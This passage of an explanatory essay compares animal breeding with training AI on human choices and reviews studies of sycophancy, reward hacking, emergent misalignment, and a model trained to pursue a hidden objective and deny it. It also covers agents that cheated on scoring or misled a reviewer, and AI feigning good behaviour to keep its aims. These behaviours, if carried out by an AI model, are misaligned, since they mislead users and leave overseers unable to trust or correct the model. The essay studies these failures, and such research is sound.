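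Lord and colleagues dispute this. The founders were not wild, because their ancestors had lived on fur farms in eastern Canada since the late nineteenth century. A photograph from 1922 shows the fur promoter Leo Frank on Prince Edward Island with a fox lying in his arms, and in 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Most of the supposed by-products had already appeared on the Canadian farms. In the later Russian populations, some were more common among the tame foxes, but none was common:

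| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Ears that stand up late | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamer foxes within the selected population were also the ones with these traits. They add that both populations were small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences between them.

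Others have defended parts of the usual account. Lyudmila Trut, who runs the experiment, disputes the argument about the foxes' origins, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. She accepts that some farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but says they made up less than 10%. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* objects that Lord and colleagues' criteria are too restrictive and exclude features that nearly all domesticated animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait domesticated animals clearly share is greater tameness, which is part of what "domesticated" means. A preliminary study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports Lord and colleagues on one point, finding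 that wild foxes differed more from both kinds of farm fox than the tame and unselected farm foxes differed from each other.

The dispute matters less for Christiano's argument than for theories of domestication, because both sides accept that the selected foxes became tamer. *Being a Dog* also reports much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, which suggests they were less afraid. Selecting on a simple test of behaviour therefore seems to have changed how the foxes react to people in general, not just what they do when a hand enters the cage.

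The critique does limit what the result shows. Belyaev was making existing tendencies more common, which is why the foxes changed so quickly. He also tried starting with wild river otters that were not used to people, but few bred in captivity and he gave up. The foxes are therefore good evidence for the first part of Christiano's claim, which concerns behaviour that already exists, but weak evidence for the second. The update rule for generators depends on its starting point in the same way.

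### The best hens and the best cages

Laying hens that share a cage can injure or kill one another by pecking. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported on a programme at Purdue University that selected whole cages instead of individual hens. Muir housed the daughters of each rooster together and bred either all the hens in a cage or none.

Yearly deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. Yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 for each hen that had started in the cages, mainly because the hens lived longer, on average 348 days of the year instead of 169. They also laid on 68% of days instead of 52%.

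Breeding from the best individual layers has a very different effect on temperament. The biologist David Sloan Wilson has described pictures Muir showed of hens from both kinds of programme after several generations. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, only three of nine hens were still alive, and they had plucked out most of one another's feathers. All nine hens from the programme that bred from the best cages were alive and fully feathered. The pictures only illustrate the difference between the two methods. An invented example shows why it arises.

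Suppose a peaceful hen lays 200 eggs a year, while a bully lays 10 more but reduces the output of each of her eight cagemates by 5. A cage with one bully produces 210 + 8 × 195 = 1,770 eggs, compared with 1,800 for a cage without bullies. A breeder who selects the hen that lays the most eggs picks the bully. Once her descendants fill the cages, each hen lays only 170 eggs, because her cagemates reduce her output by 40. Selecting the most productive cage instead favors the peaceful hens. Muir's method also benefited from keeping half-sisters together, because hens in a peaceful cage were likely to share the genes that made them peaceful.

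Both breeders want more eggs and count them correctly. The hens' temperament depends on whether the breeder compares individuals or cages, so a sensible goal is not enough. A company could make the same mistake if several AI assistants worked on one office move and managers kept the one with the best individual record. That assistant might have taken the easy tasks and left the difficult ones to the others, which managers would not reward if they judged the whole move.

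### Traits that nobody measures

Davis asked why Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not answer Christiano's argument about breeding. Sabien, who works at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he was giving his own view and argued that selection works only on traits the selector monitors. A dangerous trait that no test detects could survive in an AI system, as the orange coat did in tigers.

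Charles Darwin made a similar point about breeders in *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*).

Sabien's other example is that breeders could not produce bulldogs and pugs without breathing problems. These problems come largely from the short muzzle that breeders wanted. In terms of the equation, short muzzles and easy breathing have a strong negative correlation. Breeders could select for both and accept a longer muzzle, but they cared too little about breathing, even though anyone can hear a bulldog struggling to breathe. The tiger's coat is a better example of a trait that the selector cannot see.

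Sabien also points out that breeders start with a known animal. Dogs vary in fairly predictable ways, and small steps from an ordinary dog can lead only so far. He thinks AI systems are much less constrained and that nobody understands what happens inside them. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* makes the related objection that friendly humans already exist but aligned superhuman AI does not. Belyaev's failure with the otters supports both points. But a language model doesn't start from nothing, because it has learned from human writing how friendly people behave. It has also learned how dishonest people behave, so it is a less reliable starting point than an ordinary dog.

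The same review warns that people in a breeding programme might learn to game the metrics. Unlike a fox, a human would soon understand the purpose of a friendliness test. Boudry and Friederich consider the same possibility for AI and reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the argument risks assuming what it sets out to prove. This is a fair reply to the claim they are addressing, that selection itself will make AI systems selfish, but it does not help Christiano's breeders, because some of the people they start with would be selfish. Even an AI system that was not selfish could have a reason to pretend, if it had an aim that further training would remove and understood its situation well enough.

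Even when a dog's affection is sincere, it may not be what the breeder wanted. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay that is broadly optimistic about AI training, considers dogs a somewhat reassuring case, because many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But it raises the possibility that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners who would love them and play with them more than any human could. Dogs that love having an owner and dogs that care about human welfare behave alike as long as humans are the only owners available. The essay adds that breeders would have plenty of time to correct the dogs' aims while breeding them to be that intelligent.

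### The jump to greater power

A commenter who prefers the comparison with natural selection objects that humans made a jump in power over their surroundings, and AI systems may too, but the comparison with breeding leaves this out. Breeding a dog for friendliness involves no such jump, because even the friendliest dog depends on people for food.

Christiano's list contains a partial answer. He argues that with current ways of training AI, good behaviour does not have to survive a drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. In the same way, his imaginary breeders would test and select every generation, rather than select ordinary people once and hope that their much cleverer descendants stayed friendly.

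This deals better with growing intelligence than with growing opportunity. A company can retrain each slightly more capable version of its assistant, but it may be unable to rehearse a system's first real chance to take power, like the ruler with the distrusted general. Christiano himself accepts that, above some level of ability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training in order to preserve their influence. Good results above that level would be weak evidence of which motives a breeder or developer had selected. He does think researchers can study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous, and the breeding argument works only if they succeed.

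### Examples that a breeder cannot give

Davis thinks training has a large advantage over breeding because a developer can specify billions of inputs and the outputs the network should produce for them, while a breeder can only choose among existing animals. He asks readers to imagine breeding a dog to speak perfect English, as language models do. The essay on selective breeding adds that breeders have to wait for a useful mutation or a new combination of genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each example.

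The size of this advantage depends on the kind of training. Suppose that fox breeders test 1,000 young foxes a year for 60 years and keep the tamest fifth. Each decision conveys about 0.72 bits of information, so the programme supplies about 43,000 bits. The office managers' ten thousand picks supply at most 20,000. When the company trains on picks, it is therefore in much the same position as a breeder. Davis's billions of examples come from elsewhere, mostly the text the model first learned from.

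The company can still use the advantage if it writes examples itself. It could pair a request for a hospital evacuation plan with a sound plan that avoids the lifts, even if the assistant had never proposed such a plan. A breeder cannot do this, because describing the dog they want does not make a litter match the description.

Sabien doubts that people know which examples to choose, though he does not call the problem hopeless. He compares it to computer security and argues that developers should have to show that they have constrained every characteristic that matters. He says they have not yet begun to make a convincing case.

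Sabien sets a standard that no dog breeder has ever met. That standard is reasonable for a system that could do irreversible harm, but excessive for an office assistant whose plans people can test.

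## What language models take from human choices

Belyaev's foxes became tame quickly because some farm foxes were already fairly tame. A language model also has tendencies before anyone chooses between its answers, because it has learned from a lot of text and usually from example answers too. Researchers can save and test a copy of the model at each stage of training to see which tendencies came from people's choices and which it already had.

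### Where a model's opinions come from

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers like those that people or programs preferred. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how the second and third stages change the opinions a model expresses. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question five times at many points in its training. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic, and the researchers agreed with 92% of the judgements they sampled.

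Imitation changed these opinions early and often strongly. When the smallest model imitated WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and an older chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model imitated Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutral answers hardly increased, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The example answers leaned the same way, with 72% of sampled WildChat answers neutral and 67% of sampled Alpaca answers supportive. Developers use both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the model acquired these opinions without anyone selecting for them.

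Training on preferences changed the opinions less than imitation did. Bhatia and colleagues describe this effect as minimal or absent, which slightly understates the change in their own figures. One training method raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27 when it used UltraFeedback, a data set of choices by an AI model. With HH-RLHF, a data set of choices by crowdworkers, opinions about abortion stayed close to what they were after imitation.

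They attribute the small effect to the fact that the chosen and rejected answers in these data sets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. A choice between two answers can't show whether the chooser prefers a feature that both share. If 950 of 1,000 comparisons offered the office managers two gradual plans, the assistant could learn only from the other 50 whether managers prefer gradual moves to weekend moves.

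To check this explanation, the researchers generated two opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts and always labelled the same side as chosen. Direct preference optimization raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were chosen, but moved it only part of the way towards opposing it when the opposing answers were chosen. Standard reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model barely changed the model in either case, though a weaker penalty allowed more change. The same choices can therefore have very different effects depending on the training method, and they have more effect when they agree with what the model already tends to produce.

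### Scores that do not come from the choosers

The starting model can also affect the scores that guide training. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have trained further on human choices, so it has tendencies of its own before that training begins. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

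Their earlier work compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The new study used 54 questions and found a medium-sized difference of the same kind. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

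The language models underneath differed in the same way. To compare them, the researchers treated Llama as if somebody had trained it from Gemma, and worked back through the update rule to the scores that would have produced the change. They then weighted each word by how often the models would use it:

score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p).

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama, respectively, give the word. If p were 0.50 and q were 0.20, the score would be −0.32. Probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000 differ by a larger ratio, but the word would score only about 0.00001 because neither model is likely to use it. In the actual comparison, "Freedom" scored 0.50, the highest of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored −0.39, the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested.

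Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to overcome it, but in an exploratory test with a third model family, Qwen, 100,000 pairs did not close the gap. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the starting model.

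Preference data probably contain few questions about the greatest thing ever, so the test mainly shows what a reward model does when it has few relevant picks to learn from. For office moves, ten thousand picks may well outweigh the starting model's tendencies. For hospital evacuations, which no manager judged, the scores could depend more on the starting model than on the managers' picks. The starting model's tendencies also come from human writing, but by people other than the managers.

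### What people choose and what they want

Sycophancy is a tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistake. A model that has learned to produce what people pick may become sycophantic, because people may pick answers that please them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

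To find out whether human choices contributed, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α_1φ_1 + α_2φ_2 + … + α_23φ_23).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. A weight of 0.24 gives the answer with more of the feature a 56% chance of being chosen if the two are otherwise equal. The formula correctly predicted 71% of held-out choices. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

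A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers compared a convincing answer that agreed with it and a helpful answer that corrected it. They did not hold the misconception, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Like the administrator who does not know about the lifts, they could not favour the correct answer when they could not tell which one it was.

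The preference model behind Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgements, chose the sycophantic answer in almost half of the hardest cases. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so human choices were not its only source, but some forms increased during reinforcement learning. In another test, using the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are probably part of the cause.

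### Agreement with users who are right

Newer work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They examined three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. An AI grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of one set of test items.

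| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference between more and less | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Same difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Same difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

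Crowdworkers rewarded agreement mostly when the user was right. Arena voters rewarded it most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Community Alignment participants slightly preferred the answer that agreed less in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this difference partly to people's different roles. Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, much as managers judge plans for their own projects, which is some reason to expect managers to favour plans that confirm what they already believe.

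Even when people have good reasons for choosing responses that agree with the user, a model trained on their choices can learn the wrong lesson. If most users' claims are correct, agreeing with the user and being correct usually coincide in the recorded choices, much as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. The paper raises this possibility but does not test it, because the researchers analysed the choices without training any model on them.

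### The GPT-4o update

A failure of this kind reached ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the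 users' response.

OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. It is better evidence about how to test a model. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the model was seeking approval too much. The testers who had doubts were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. If the office company checks its assistant only by asking managers which plans they like, its test will have the same weakness.

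Information about the user can also make a finished model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models requests from invented users and counted how often the models agreed when they should have objected. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the request raised the rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. We would expect these results if the models predict what a particular person would like, but a model could also agree more because it gives the user's background too much weight. The study did not examine how the models acquired the tendency, and the models' developers had used different mixtures of human and automated feedback.

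### When a program does the choosing

Much current training uses automated graders, whose scores are weaker evidence of what people would choose. A program rewards any output that passes its check, even one a person would immediately reject. People still write the instructions for many graders, or have another model write them, but a sensible instruction can reward something nobody wanted.

To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote the grading instructions, which didn't mention sycophancy. For social harmony, it told the grader to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a grader that favoured the value and one with a grader that favoured its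 opposite.

After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. With a neutral grader, the rate was 37.9%. The gap between the two groups had been only 0.3 points after ten steps, and by the end it went in the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6.0 points. OpenAI had likewise warned in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that training can pick up an unwanted incentive from well-meant instructions, but the effect was small even for values selected to produce it.

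Reward hacking is a more direct failure, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. A model asked to write a working program might instead make the testing software report success. Some systems also investigate the grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in an incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

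### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on very different tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selection of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example claiming that AI should rule over humans. The original model never gave harmful or hostile answers to those questions.

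The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The answers contained the same flaws, but training on them did not produce the hostile behaviour, so the code alone cannot explain it. With the new requests, the answers resemble the work of somebody helping the user rather than deceiving them. Training apparently strengthened a general tendency that explained the answers, and the wording of the request affected which one.

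The model in this experiment only imitated what the researchers gave it, so nobody selected between answers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) found a similar effect with automated selection. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed such cheating.

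After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on human preferences restored good behaviour in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted more independently, which a check limited to conversations would have missed.

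The wider effects of rewarding the same act also depended on whether the act broke the instructions or followed them. When the training instructions said that exploiting the grader was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

Both studies used training data in which the bad behaviour was common, and the second deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so they don't show that a few careless picks would make an office assistant hostile. But they show that a record of picks doesn't fully describe what training teaches. Suppose managers repeatedly picked plans that concealed a cost. Training might strengthen only a habit of concealing costs, or a broader tendency to deceive. An instruction to leave costs to the finance department would make the same omission innocent. Nobody has tested this case.

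### An objective hidden behind good behaviour

The experiments above infer a model's tendencies from its behaviour, but a model that behaves well in every test may still follow an objective that the tests do not reveal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately created such a model. They gave it invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, for example that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to avoid admitting this.

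The model also exploited the remaining five biases, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would favour, rather than 47 separate habits. The office assistant could develop a very similar objective, aiming for whatever the managers would pick instead of a successful move.

Four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. With only four teams, the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the point that the same behaviour is often consistent with several objectives.

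Planting an objective in a language model can prove that a model can pursue a general aim across many situations while appearing to be an ordinary assistant. It also gives researchers a known answer to test their methods against, which they do not have for normally trained models. It cannot prove that training on human choices produces such objectives, or how often, because the researchers wrote the objective into the training documents instead of relying on a selector to favour it by accident.

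Finding a planted objective is also limited evidence that auditors would find one that arose naturally. The training data in this case described the biases in plain English, so a search could find them. The office managers' record contains only the plans and which ones the managers picked. If the assistant had learned to aim at looking thorough, no document would state that aim, and it might not neatly match any English phrase. Auditors would have to rely more on the model's internal activity and on requests where sound plans and impressive plans differ.

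### Good conduct on new tasks

Failures attract more study than successes, but language models do useful work on many requests that nobody judged in training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) provide early evidence of this from people's choices in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 on example answers and then on people's rankings of answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

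People who had not supplied any of the training data preferred the trained models about as often as those who had. The models also followed instructions in languages other than English and about computer code, although the training data contained few examples of either. They had therefore learned more from the rankings and examples than a list of approved answers, and what they learned was not specific to the people who chose. However, the models sometimes accepted a false assumption in a question, and the researchers measured success largely by what people preferred. The study is strong evidence that models can learn to produce what people like on new requests, but weaker evidence that they adopt people's aims.

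More recent evidence comes from automated selection. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They tried their methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, training for about 30 minutes per attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

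Three to five public tests determined the score of each method. For every test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose that a method raises the score on one test from 0.40 to 0.70, which closes half the distance to 1, and on another from 0.60 to 0.68, which closes a fifth. Its overall score is √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. If either test score had not improved, the overall score would have been zero, so a method had to improve every test score to succeed.

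For all ten kinds of behaviour, the best method also improved the result on a further test hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an automated auditor that invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of behaviour and conversation length. About three quarters of the methods used answers written by the model being trained. So the models could already produce much of the better behaviour, and training made it more frequent, as the update rule would suggest.

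The size of the improvement varied. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, who could not test and revise their ideas. In runs that compared different arrangements of the agents on sycophancy, all closed less than 30%. Instruction-following became somewhat worse in all ten cases, but never enough to fail the researchers' check, which was designed to catch large losses.

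Chen and colleagues then tried a model closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some of its training in good conduct but not most of it. With about 2,400 examples, the model's score in Petri's audits reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score itself, so this result is less independent than the earlier audits. Still, a few thousand examples improved conduct across ten problems, which suggests that good behaviour can spread from narrow training, as bad behaviour did in the insecure-code experiment.

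The researchers flagged as cheating 39 of the 1,601 attempts made by the agents that developed the methods. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Raising the score was the agents' assigned task, so the cheating is not evidence that they had a lasting objective of their own. The researchers did not choose any of the flagged attempts as the method they reported for a problem.

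The tests mattered as much as the training. When the agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the result did not generalize, while using several tests that checked for the same fault in different ways led to broader improvement. Picks by managers who all read plans in the same way are more like a single test. Besides evacuation drills, the office company could use reviews by fire officers and reports on how earlier moves turned out. A plan that only looks thorough would be unlikely to do well on all of them. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the company would have to repeat such tests whenever it trained the assistant further.
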